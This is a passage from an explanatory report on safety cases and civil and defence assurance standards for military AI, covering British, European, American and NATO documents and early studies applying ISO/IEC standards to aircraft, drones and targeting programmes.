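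Process evidence also matters when the product keeps changing. If the supplier retrains the detector every month, the army cannot repeat a full trial each time. It may have to rely partly on the supplier's process for deciding which changes need new tests. The safety argument still needs some test results from the current version.

### The framework proposed for the US Department of Defense

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to American military AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Most of them worked in the Department of Defense's office for digital technology and AI. They propose the same top-level claim for every system, which is that it will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and over its whole life.

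This is broader than a safety claim because the framework counts damage to the mission as a harm. A truck that brakes for shadows and never delivers its water also fails. Putting safety and effectiveness into one case lets a reviewer see how a more sensitive detector affects deliveries. It could also hide how much risk to pedestrians the army accepted for speed, unless the case argues for safety and effectiveness separately.

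The work has three phases. In the first, the developers describe the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They also break the top claim into smaller claims and decide what evidence they need and who will review it. In the second, they assess the system, fix the problems they find, check the fixes and repeat until the people responsible accept the case. In the third, once the system is in service, they watch for changes in its inputs and performance, control retraining, deal with accidents and reassess the system at intervals.

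One aim of a single safety case is to combine reviews that separate offices now carry out. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look for familiar software weaknesses but do not check whether altered inputs can fool the model. They also describe a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not consider that a deceptive pattern could make it swerve. The robot passes both reviews, though neither has examined whether fooling the model could cause an accident. A single safety case would need a claim about that risk and evidence to support it.

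The framework draws on several civil standards, including ISO 31000 on risk management and IEC 61508. It requires risk assessments but lets developers choose the method, so they can use ISO and IEC documents alongside the department's own standards. The researchers say that engineers often ignore this literature when working on AI, and that much of it addresses only risks of direct physical harm.

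It sets no limits for performance or risk and assigns no roles. Like the civil standards, it leaves someone in the department to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use needs more detail and leave templates and worked examples to future work. The structure is sensible for a military safety case, but it does not yet show that such a case would identify a dangerous system.

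### Safety cases for other kinds of AI

The truck's detector has one task, and people can check its answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why generative models and AI agents are harder to fit into a traditional safety case. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot start from a full specification. There is often no agreed right answer to test against. An outside company may also update the model without telling the organisation that uses it.

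Suppose an army uses a language model from an outside supplier to build a program that advises commanders. If the supplier changes the model after the army has tested it, the test results are for a different version from the one in use. The army could require a fixed version in its contract or repeat a set of tests before every use. If it does neither, the change makes its safety case out of date, even though nobody made a mistake.

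Lee and colleagues sort the claims, arguments and evidence that such cases use, and provide templates for combining them. For example, a developer can make a comparative argument that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This helps when no right answer exists, but nobody may have measured how often the old system was wrong. An army could show that its program agrees with staff officers 95% of the time and still not know whether either gives good advice. A developer can also argue that a model is unable to do something harmful. A model that failed to do it in tests may succeed later with a different prompt or extra tools, so this argument needs to be renewed regularly. The paper's main case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, where mistakes can waste money or treat bidders unfairly but rarely kill anyone.

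The method in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) starts from known weaknesses of AI. A development team lists the concerns that apply to its system, such as poor robustness or wrong labels, and breaks each one down until it can write requirements that are either met or not. For a driverless regional train, robustness includes coping with fog and heavy rain, which would not matter inside a factory. Some requirements rely on judgement, such as approval of the model's design by a set number of independent experts. The researchers warn that a threshold for one component can give false confidence about the whole system. The method also covers only concerns that somebody has already identified.

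Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before focusing on the AI. This makes sense for the truck, because if a fence can keep people off part of the route, the army can rely less on the detector there. Adelard also warns that operators may have to recognise an AI's characteristic faults as they emerge. A remote driver who has watched the truck drive perfectly for six months may be badly prepared for this.

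### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

The main criticism of safety cases is that a team required to show that its truck is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The author chooses the claims, the evidence and often the thresholds, and usually works for an organisation that wants approval. The result can be misleading even if nobody lies. For example, the team may test in fog, get poor results, decide that the fog was unrealistic and leave the test out.

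ASEMS warns that GSN can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour" if people apply it badly, and that reviewers find it harder to spot what is missing than to check what is there. For example, a diagram with 40 goals, each supported by evidence, looks complete even if someone forgot a hazard.

ISO/IEC/IEEE recommend assessing claims in a balanced way to remove unconscious bias, for instance by presenting as much uncertainty as possible. SCSC call critical evaluation essential during writing, approval and maintenance. Both rely on people to follow the advice, but authors working to a deadline have reasons to skip it.

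One response is independent challenge, in which a reviewer with no stake in approval tries to break the argument. The reviewer needs enough time, access and knowledge to do this. For the truck, the reviewer could choose some of the test conditions and run the trials without the supplier's staff. This works only if the reviewer can delay approval, because otherwise the team can ignore the reviewer's objections.

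Another reply is to put the counter-evidence into the case. Since 2021, GSN has had an arrow for challenges. A reviewer can rebut a claim with a supported argument against it, or undercut it by citing evidence that casts doubt on it. Suppose the team claims that the scanner stops the truck whenever the detector misses someone. The reviewer adds a trial in which both failed in fog, and marks the claim as defeated. The team might respond with a rule that the truck may not drive in fog. It then has to narrow the context of the top claim and show that the truck can recognise fog. Later readers of the case can see the objection and judge the team's response.

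This makes a bad result harder to hide, but the team writing the case can still influence its conclusions. SCSC leave experts to judge how far the defeat of one claim weakens the claims above it, and a finished case may include doubts that the team has accepted. A biased team could treat the fog trial as a minor exception. Starting from a published list of AI weaknesses, as Schnitzer and colleagues do, limits the team's choice of what to look for, although the team still decides which weaknesses apply.

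A supplier can also bias a checklist by choosing favourable tests. But a safety case depends more on how well its author persuades, so an army that pays for one also needs to pay for an independent reviewer.

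## What defence authorities have adopted

A defence ministry's rules determine who writes and approves the safety case and which standards it may use. They can require a civil standard, recommend it, allow it or omit it. None of the British or European documents below appears to require an SC 42 standard, though several allow one.

### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The main British document is JSP 936 Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It binds the ministry and the armed forces, and suppliers through their contracts. It covers AI at every stage from early research to disposal. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, planning tools for commanders and language models in personnel departments. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools.

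The ministry uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones, much as ISO and IEC use "shall" and "should". Most of JSP 936's provisions on civil standards are recommendations. Its primary software standard is Def Stan 00-055, and Def Stan 00-056 covers whole-system safety. Programmes should adopt civil standards where possible, after checking that they suit the purpose, and consult military standards for the military delta, which is whatever military use requires beyond the civil standard.

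The one mandatory requirement is that organisations developing AI review the latest government and commercial standards and consider applying them, even where they are optional. A truck project that never looked at ISO/IEC TR 5469 would probably be in breach, but one that read it and chose something else would not.

One of the 13 references in JSP 936 is an ISO standard, the 2010 edition of a document on the ergonomics of interactive systems, which ISO replaced in 2019. None of the 13 comes from SC 42, although SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 in 2023, the year before the directive. The ministry seems to have relied on British academic work instead. For example, it recommends that teams show their data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and it took these four properties from a 2021 survey by Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson. Calinescu and Paterson also helped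 write AMLAS, the York method for safety cases about machine learning.

The military delta covers operating conditions as well as standards. When the ministry buys a civil robot or vehicle with AI, the project team must identify how the military operational design domain (ODD) differs from the one the designers assumed, and test how much performance drops. For a port truck, the team might list unpaved tracks, smoke, jammed navigation and people who want to stop the vehicle, then test the person detector against each. The supplier's civil test results are still useful as a baseline, but they are not enough to complete the case.

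Many of the other duties resemble what the ISO and IEC documents cover:

- The team must analyse the hazards that the AI introduces and pass them to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.
- It must keep separate data for training, for testing during development and for independent verification.
- It must test across the whole ODD, including the edges, and show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside it.
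- After retraining, it must test old abilities as well as new ones, in case the model has lost some.
- Once the system is in service, it must monitor both the AI's performance and the conditions it works in.

JSP 936 also addresses trained networks, in which a requirement cannot be traced to specific code. Where a model learns a required behaviour from data, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the requirement.

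For programs that give advice, the team should identify what other information the user has and where it came from. If a program marks enemy tanks on a map, an officer who also has reports from scouts depends less on the program than one who has only the map. If the program supports an important or risky decision, an expert should check its output.

Like the civil standards, the directive sets no maximum error rate. Confidence in a system has to match how much people rely on it, and whoever owns the risk judges whether the evidence is good enough. A team can argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or software it replaces. But the ministry must not adopt the AI if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

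ISO/IEC 42001 could most clearly be used under JSP 936's rules on suppliers. Teams must require suppliers to show that they can deliver to the necessary level of confidence. For a safety-related model, this means having the right people, processes and experience, and evidence that supports the safety argument. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help show that a supplier has the right processes, but it would add little to the evidence about the model.

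In a cover note, the ministry described much of the directive as an ideal end state because many supporting tools were still in development. It also promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. It is unclear whether a new version has followed. Guidance belongs in Part 2, which the public could not obtain, according to the Centre for Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources*. Part 2 might therefore recommend ISO/IEC standards without outsiders knowing.

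### The two Defence Standards

Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), sets requirements for contractors. It takes effect when a contract cites it. In the 2023 issue the ministry changed every "should" requirement to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity, although a contract can still leave out requirements that do not apply. The standard has three main groups of requirements:

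1. **Safety management.** The contractor needs a safety plan, competent staff, committees and audits.
2. **Safety engineering.** It has to find and track hazards, analyse how the product could fail, estimate the risks and produce a safety case.
3. **Safety in service.** This applies where the contractor supports or operates the system after delivery.

In 00-056, "safe" concerns death, physical or psychological injury and damage to health, among both ministry staff and the general public. Reliability and mission success count only where they affect somebody's life or health. If the supply truck stops for a shadow in a quiet depot, 00-056 does not cover the failure, but it does cover the same fault if the truck stops during an ambush with soldiers aboard.

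The ministry requires risk to life to be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Where a risk is broadly acceptable, following current standards and good practice can be enough to meet this requirement. Where a risk is higher but still tolerable, the ministry must also consider further measures, until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. It must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost.

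Suppose a second sensor on every supply truck would prevent one death over the life of the fleet. If fitting the whole fleet cost £500,000, the army would find it very hard to justify leaving the sensor out, but if it cost £500 million, the army could reasonably argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

The ALARP test is stricter than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, which allows an army to accept a truck that meets the army's own criteria. ALARP requires the army to lower the truck's speed limit if that would cut the risk further and barely delay deliveries, even when the truck already meets those criteria.

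Contractors may use another standard in place of 00-056, but it has to contain equivalent safety management requirements and produce equivalent evidence. If it does not, the contractor must write further safety requirements to fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42001 would leave a large gap, because it requires no safety case and lets the organisation choose its own risk criteria. IEC 61508 would leave a smaller one, because it requires hazard analysis and evidence about a particular safety function.

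The ministry appoints one person accountable for buying the system and another for operating it. Only accountable people can judge whether the risk is acceptable, even when the contractor's documents are complete. The operator draws on the buyer's safety case and may write a separate one where the actual use differs. If the ministry bought a truck for depots at home and the army then sent it abroad, most of what is specific to military use would appear in the operator's safety case.

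Def Stan 00-055 covers programmable elements, the Ministry of Defence's term for software and programmable hardware. The current issue, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), sets requirements for design integrity, which is roughly how far a design is free of flaws that could contribute to a hazard. The concept predates the present interest in AI. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, told staff about an interim issue of 00-055 in June 2015 in its bulletin *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015). According to JSP 936, the standard now addresses machine learning but no other kind of AI, so a team with a rule-based planner may need to work out additional measures.

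Defence authorities have formal procedures for adopting civil standards. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2016), now superseded, had a section on selecting and agreeing a standard, an annex on adopting an "open standard", and another on risks unique to military use. A contractor could therefore build on a published standard from outside the ministry and add whatever that standard lacked. The Defence Safety Authority's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions, keeps this approach. It covers agreeing an open standard, agreeing the amount and detail of safety evidence, and having the software evaluated independently.

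A contractor for the loitering munition might propose IEC 61508 for the software that keeps the warhead from arming on the launcher. The contractor could not sensibly propose TR 5469 for the function that calls off an attack, because a Technical Report contains no requirements to agree on. TS 22440 would be a better candidate once ISO and IEC publish it. The ministry could accept TS 22440 under this procedure without rewriting its own standards, which may be one reason it has felt little need to name SC 42 documents.

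### Military aviation

Britain's regulator for military air safety, the Military Aviation Authority, addressed AI further in October 2025 with notice MAA/RN/2025/04, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). The notice gives guidance on AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. Its starting principle is that the applicant needs enough evidence of the right kinds, as with any other way of developing a system. The authority acknowledges that the risks may be hard to quantify, and wants the safety case to include that uncertainty.

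For aircraft that need certification, the applicant should raise a formal review item and agree with the authority how to assure the AI. The notice suggests four sources of help:

- EASA's machine learning guidance for civil aviation
- AMLAS
- a process standard that two aviation standards groups, EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, are developing together
- a set of safety objectives for autonomous systems from SCSC

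The authority's existing frameworks include the Defence Standards and DO-178C, the main civil standard for airborne software, but no ISO or IEC standard. The civil standards used in military aviation come from aviation bodies. An applicant could submit evidence based on TR 5469 without breaking any rule, but would have to explain why it suits an aircraft.

The joint process standard is due to become ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In May 2025 the European Defence Agency reported that the groups were finalising it, and in October the British notice still described it as in development. It is unclear whether they have published it since. The standard will cover data, model design, verification and certification, and how model development fits into the development of the aircraft's other software and hardware. The first issue covers only models trained on labelled examples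 before they enter service.

Its development process has the shape of a W. In the usual V, engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests. The W adds a second V:

1. On a development computer, the team defines what the AI has to do and the conditions it has to work in. It prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it.
2. For the aircraft's own computer, the team designs the software and hardware that will run the model. It then verifies the result again on that computer.

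The second round is needed because engineers often shrink a model to fit a small processor, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, and the smaller version may give different answers. The process also treats the model as one unit with the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs, because testing the model alone would reveal little about how it performs in the aircraft.

For early projects, the Military Aviation Authority recommends large, high-quality data sets and models that stay fixed once in use. A system that keeps adjusting its own behaviour in flight would face significant certification problems. Designers can also make the AI less safety-critical by adding a conventional safety monitor, the approach TR 5469 favours.

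When AI replaces a person or older software, the applicant may argue that it performs at least as well overall. Suppose that in 100,000 conflicts between aircraft, air traffic controllers miss 20, and a new program misses 15 but produces more false alarms. The program beats the existing target on missed conflicts, but the applicant would still have to show that the false alarms don't cause other accidents.

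How closely a drone that does not need certification is scrutinised depends on the risk it poses to people, its technical characteristics and how the operator plans to use it. A small surveillance drone over an empty range would need less evidence than a large one above a town. If the evidence for the AI is incomplete, the operator may need a manual override, a kill switch or limits on where the drone flies.

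If no suitable AI standard exists, or the AI is too unpredictable for the applicant to show compliance, the authority requires the applicant to argue from basic regulatory principles in the safety case. The evidence comes from trials, tests and analysis, and from continued monitoring for signs that the system is unsafe. Because nobody can test every foreseeable condition, the applicant must also assume that the AI may behave abnormally and plan for it.

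So a missing standard does not prevent approval in British military aviation, but the applicant has to argue more of the case. An ISO or IEC standard could shorten some of those arguments, for instance by supplying an agreed method for checking data.

### Named officers and a handbook

JSP 936 requires each part of the Ministry of Defence to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated one, including the army, the navy, the air force and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers submit annual statements, backed by auditable evidence, on whether their organisation follows AI policy. The officers do not certify individual systems. The ministry described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage".

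Much of this resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 management system. The ministry has a policy, named people with authority, risk assessments and a yearly report to senior leadership. A British command that wanted a certificate would probably already have many of the documents an auditor would want. The ministry's system lacks an outside auditor, however. Its ethics advisory panel, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society, had met ten times by the time of the report. The panel advises on policy and reviews case studies, but does not audit organisations against a list of requirements.

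In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre added the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, a practical guide to meeting JSP 936. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes templates, checklists and a map of who has to do what. A model card is a short record of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card does the same for the whole system and its surroundings. For the program that marks enemy tanks, the model card might report how often the model mistakes lorries for tanks, while the system card would describe what an officer does when the program marks a vehicle.

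The handbook treats assurance as a cycle in which teams keep reviewing risks and benefits. Suppliers should expect to update their evidence after delivery, but they need not appoint their own Responsible AI Senior Officer. The handbook's legal and ethical content was still in development when Whittaker wrote. It is unclear whether the handbook refers to any SC 42 standard, but the cards could easily include results from tests under one, such as a robustness test under ISO/IEC 24029-2.

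The ministry may not have enough specialists to check such evidence. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that Britain help a market of trusted suppliers and assurance providers to grow. Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 could join this market, though they would need to learn to assess products as well as processes.

### The European Defence Agency's list

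The European Defence Agency has looked at ISO/IEC AI standards more directly than the UK Ministry of Defence has. Its May 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence is a "food for thought" document that does not bind EU member states. An annex lists 56 standards, of which 42 have an ISO/IEC number and one more, on ethical values in design, is joint with IEEE.

The remaining 13 include IEC 61508, the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, the planned ED-324, and a railway signalling standard. None of the 56 is a defence standard. The agency describes them as carefully selected, but the annex gives only a category and a date or status for each. It does not indicate which ones a ministry should use for a truck or a missile, or which parts to leave out.

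The annex marks 22 of the 42 ISO/IEC documents as proposals or still under development, but some of these labels were out of date when the annex was published. It lists TR 5469 as under development and ISO/PAS 8800 as about to be published, although both had come out in 2024. It labels ISO/IEC 42001 as both a final draft and "published".

A subtler mistake is that the annex lists ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods for checking the robustness of neural networks, as a Technical Report when it is an International Standard. A buyer who knows that Technical Reports cannot contain requirements might pass over a document that a contract could usefully cite. Anyone using the list should check each entry against the ISO catalogue.

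The agency treats the list as a first step and recommends that an expert group select best-practice standards for defence and identify where new ones are needed. It is unclear whether any group has since made that selection.

### The gaps the agency found

The European Defence Agency says that the existing standards cover terminology and general guidance fairly well, but that most apply to every sector and defence needs more specific ones. The agency names five gaps.

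Mission risk is perhaps the most basic of these. Safety standards deal mainly with accidents, but an armed force also has to consider mission failure, often caused by an enemy. In the agency's example of a military aircraft, a switch that prevents a missile from firing while the aircraft is on the ground is a safety measure. Flares that draw away an enemy missile help the aircraft survive, which the agency classes as a mission matter rather than a safety one. A civil standard could help with the switch but would be of little use for deciding whether the software that releases the flares is good enough.

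The distinction does not always hold, because Def Stan 00-056 treats survivability as a safety matter wherever it affects risk to life. For example, the crew may die if the flares fail. A buyer who combines British and European documents should decide early which failures to include in the safety case.

The agency also wants standards to cover autonomy in more depth for military purposes. It defines autonomy as a system's ability to pursue its goals without outside control, including, in defence, coping with deliberate attempts to make the mission fail. A driverless port truck that loses its radio link can wait for a technician, but a military truck may have to decide whether to go on, turn back or hide.

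Data are often scarce. There may be only a few pictures of a new enemy vehicle, and secrecy rules may keep them from the engineers who need them. A mission in a new region can also make old data obsolete. The agency suggests using artificial data and models that need fewer examples, including models first trained for civil protection. It also calls for ways to measure whether artificial data resemble real data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series can help a team identify a shortage of data, but it cannot supply the missing data.

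The agency uses the term incremental qualification for approving frequent small updates without repeating the whole approval process. It gives the example of an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. A model on a fighter aircraft has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it stops detecting the batteries. The air force wants to retrain it before the next day's mission, but full approval could take far longer than one night.

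Civil practice offers little help with this. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a carmaker repeats validation and approval after retraining, and it can normally delay an update until both are done. An air force may lose aircraft during such a delay if its current model cannot detect certain air-defence batteries, but if it rushes the update, it may field a model that no longer recognises something else. The agency proposes agreeing the stages of testing with the approving authorities in advance and introducing each new model gradually. This seems sensible, but the proposal does not specify which tests a team could safely skip when it has to update a model overnight.

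The last gap is that most standards work on trustworthy AI still concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Armed forces also want systems that learn by trial and error, and hybrids that combine learned models with written rules. The first issue of ED-324 is likewise limited to supervised learning.

The white paper also covers dependence on foreign technology, which civil standards seldom address. A supplier with an excellent management system may still lose access to a model or chip because of export rules. The agency reports a proposal from a European air combat project to treat such dependence as a risk rather than ban foreign AI. For instance, an air force might accept a non-European model if an independent monitor could reliably detect unintended behaviour.

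The agency recommends that AI procurement include a technical risk assessment before the design is final. The buyer links each risk to measurable properties, chosen from a list of 45, and the supplier designs measures to reduce the risk. Tests of the same properties then show how much risk remains. For the truck, the buyer might link the risk of hitting a soldier in camouflage to robustness and data completeness. ISO/IEC standards could supply some of the measurements, but the buyer would still have to choose the acceptable values.

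### The United States

American forces have long had their own safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which dates from 2012. The European Defence Agency quotes its definition of safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. This covers more than the British "risk to life". A drone crash in an empty desert, for example, is a safety failure under the American definition but would not normally be one under Def Stan 00-056. The aim of MIL-STD-882E is acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost.

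Engineers using MIL-STD-882E grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and a more serious combination needs approval from a more senior official. For software, they replace likelihood with how much control the software has. If a supply truck's detector alone decides whether to brake for people, its software falls into the highest grade. The team then has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it thoroughly for safety. An independent scanner that can also apply the brakes may lower the grade.

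This method has two weaknesses for AI. Analysing a neural network's code reveals little about what it has learned. The method also sets lower requirements for software that only informs people, because a person can catch an error before it causes harm. The program that marks enemy tanks would therefore get a lower grade than the truck's detector, even though a tired officer may accept its marks without question.

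The 2012 text is older than SC 42, so it could not have drawn on the committee's work. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any later change to it refers to SC 42 standards or whether a replacement is close.

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest publicly reported version took effect on 25 January 2023. According to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, including against an adaptive enemy, and retesting after changes to the system. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

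ISO/IEC TS 8200, on control, could help a team document how an operator stops a loitering munition and how long that takes, but it could not establish that the operator exercises enough judgement over the attack to satisfy the directive.

The Pentagon has also published guidance on testing and managing AI. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, contains questions for project teams. These include whether the team and the supplier have agreed who is accountable if something goes wrong, whether the contract gives the team access to the data and lets it audit the model, and whether the team has budgeted for monitoring, retraining and tests of how people work with the system.

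These questions overlap with the ISO/IEC 42001 controls on suppliers, data and monitoring. The toolkit is more useful in one respect, because it prompts the buyer to secure rights and money before signing. It is unclear whether the toolkit or the manual cites SC 42 standards, or whether both are still in force unchanged. The framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed does draw on civil standards, but programmes are not obliged to follow it.

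### NATO, China and India

NATO generally prefers adopting a suitable civil standard to writing its own. For example, its quality assurance publication AQAP-2110 incorporates the requirements of ISO 9001 and adds military ones, such as access for government inspectors. A supplier with an ISO 9001 certificate therefore meets many of AQAP-2110's requirements, but not all. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same layout as ISO 9001, so NATO could adopt it in the same way and add requirements on enemy interference, secrecy and weapons.

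It is unclear whether NATO intends to do this. The Cove reports that NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. They call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility, but they are too general for an auditor to check much against them. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO announced the project in February 2023 and hoped to finish it that year, but the British Ministry of Defence still described it as in development in November 2024. Britain plans to use the results in later versions of JSP 936.

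A NATO certificate would be most useful when allies share systems. Under JSP 936, British officers must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy before their forces use it. If every ally reviews the same mapping software separately, each may request different evidence. A common certificate could reduce these repeated reviews if allies agree on what it covers and trust one another's auditors.

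China helps to write the SC 42 standards, but that does not show that its armed forces use them. China has a separate series of national military standards, and the one on quality management builds on ISO 9001, as NATO's does. China could likewise base a military AI standard on the SC 42 standards, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

India's armed forces introduced a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted several SC 42 documents as national standards, so Indian suppliers can easily obtain them. It is unclear whether the military framework relies on these documents.

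### Who requires, recommends or omits ISO/IEC AI standards

The table covers SC 42's AI standards. "Unclear" means that the document may or may not refer to them.

| Authority | Document | Force | Position on ISO/IEC AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | JSP 936 Part 1 | Binding within the ministry | Names none, but teams must review commercial standards and should adopt civil ones where possible |
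| Britain | Def Stan 00-056 | Binding through contracts | Allows alternative standards if the contractor makes up any shortfall |
| Britain | Def Stan 00-055 | Binding through contracts | Probably allows them as agreed open standards |
| Britain | MAA/RN/2025/04 | Guidance | Names none, and recommends AMLAS and aviation sources |
| Britain | *AI Practitioner's Handbook* | Guidance | Unclear |
| European Union | Defence agency's white paper and annex | Advice to member states | Lists 43, including one joint with IEEE, without requiring any |
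| United States | MIL-STD-882E | Binding through contracts | Absent from the 2012 text, which predates them; unclear for later changes |
| United States | Directive 3000.09 and AI test guidance | Varies by document | Unclear |
| NATO | Planned certification standard | In development in November 2024 | Unclear |
| China | National military standards | Unclear for AI | Unclear |

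## What happened when such requirements were applied to particular systems and programmes

A project team may be unable to use a civil standard even if its defence ministry allows it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published a few studies of whether such requirements could be used in practice. Some tried to turn ISO and IEC documents into working rules for aircraft and drones. Others worked through defence directives to see where a team would get stuck, and one group carried out an outside assessment of AI in two civil organisations. These studies can show whether requirements are clear, complete and usable, but none measured whether any system became safer.

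### Turning ISO and IEC documents into working requirements

Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation*, propose a way to build a certification standard for AI in combat aircraft. They start with a first version drawn from documents that aviation authorities already use, including European military airworthiness rules, an American military handbook, DO-178C and EASA's machine learning guidance. They then take further documents one at a time, summarise each one, compare its contents with the first version under a fixed set of headings, and list any needs that the first version does not meet.

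Their worked example is ISO/IEC TR 24028, SC 42's overview of trustworthiness in AI. One of its topics is updating a model, and it passes through the method like this:

1. Under "regulatory coverage", the researchers note that TR 24028 mentions model updates and that their first version does not.
2. Under "technical objectives", they suggest studying incremental learning, in which a model learns from new data without starting again. It could help define requirements for continuing airworthiness, which means keeping an aircraft safe after its first approval.
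3. Under "technical requirements", they find nothing in TR 24028 to adopt.
4. Under "AI assurance", they conclude that the new standard should cover assurance during updates.
5. They add updates to the list of needs.

The result identifies work to be done but does not set a requirement. A requirement would have to state, for example, which tests an air force must repeat before an updated model flies, and what results it needs. TR 24028 could not have supplied that because it is a Technical Report, a type of document that does not contain requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 and part 3 of the 5259 series do contain them, so either would be a better test of the method.

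The researchers found nothing in TR 24028 under eight of the 21 headings, including tool qualification and adaptive AI. But it did expose a gap in the aviation sources, since the first version did not cover people who trust an AI system in situations it cannot handle. A general civil document can therefore be useful even to specialists. The researchers call their method efficient, but they did not time it, have a second team repeat it or try the result on an aircraft.

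GuardAI, a civil research project funded by the EU, works on AI that runs on board drones and vehicles or in 5G network equipment. It had to choose from far more documents. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project listed every standard from five committees and then narrowed the list.

| Stage | Published standards left | Drafts left |
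|---|---|---|
| Full list | 734 | 152 |
| First filter | 179 | 77 |
| Check of titles | 152 | 37 |
| Check of scopes | 28 | 19 |
| Final selection | 28 for a public list, including 2 for closer study | 4 |

Reading the scopes ruled out 124 of the 152 published standards whose titles had looked relevant. The starting list came only from the five committees, which cover AI, information security and testing. It therefore left out IEC 61508, which comes from a different committee, and the aviation and defence standards that a military team would need.

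GuardAI chose two standards on the robustness of neural networks for closer study, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, and presented them at a seminar for its partners. Mavroyiannos and colleagues explain why the pair suits the project but report no results from applying it to a network, so the selection is not evidence that the standards work on a drone. They also describe 24029-2 as a source of testing techniques, but it deals with formal methods, so a partner who wanted a procedure for field tests would have to look elsewhere.

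GuardAI did use a different standard, ISO/IEC 5259-1 on data quality. The team collecting images from surveillance drones based its working rules on it, and an auditor could check each step they required. The team sampled one video frame in twelve, discarded those with significant motion blur, and labelled the rest with a single tool. It also checked each batch of labels by hand and obscured faces and number plates.

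Mavroyiannos and colleagues conclude that the data set meets the standards for safety-critical machine learning. That conclusion is too strong, because part 1 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series only introduces the concepts. They also do not report how many labels were wrong. A rule that makes sense for civil surveillance could harm a military user, because a drone dodging gunfire will record blurred pictures, and a model that has never trained on such pictures may fail at that moment.

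### Working through defence rules on paper

The Pentagon buys much of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which has a planning phase followed by repeated short rounds of development and release. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) asked whether the official guidance would lead a team to plan the controls that an AI system needs. They used an invented programme because studying real ones would have taken years and required access to internal files.

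Their fictional "Targeting AI" combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to run near the front line with an unreliable connection. For comparison, they invented a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. If the guidance had been too vague for both programs, the problem would have been the pathway in general rather than its treatment of AI.

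Lugo and Davis worked through five planning tasks for both programs, using about 20 policy and guidance documents. They rated the guidance for each task as explicit if it gave a direct instruction, such as by stating who must do something or what a plan must contain. They rated it partial if it was relevant but too vague for teams to apply consistently, and absent if there was none. The guidance was generally good enough for the flight planner. For the targeting program, it was explicit on one task and partial on the other four.

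None of the documents they list is an ISO or IEC standard, so the last column below goes beyond their study to give civil documents that cover similar ground.

| Planning task | Rating for the targeting program | What the guidance leaves open | Civil document that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | How to record where data came from, check labels and track versions | ISO/IEC 5259 series |
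| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the team finds the separate guidance on AI | ISO/IEC 42119 series |
| Security and traceability | Partial | How to record which data and model went into each release | ISO/IEC 42001 controls on data and records |
| Support in service | Partial | How far performance may fall before the team must retrain the model or seek new approval | None sets a threshold |
| Human oversight | Partial | When somebody must check that operators can override the system | ISO/IEC TS 8200 |

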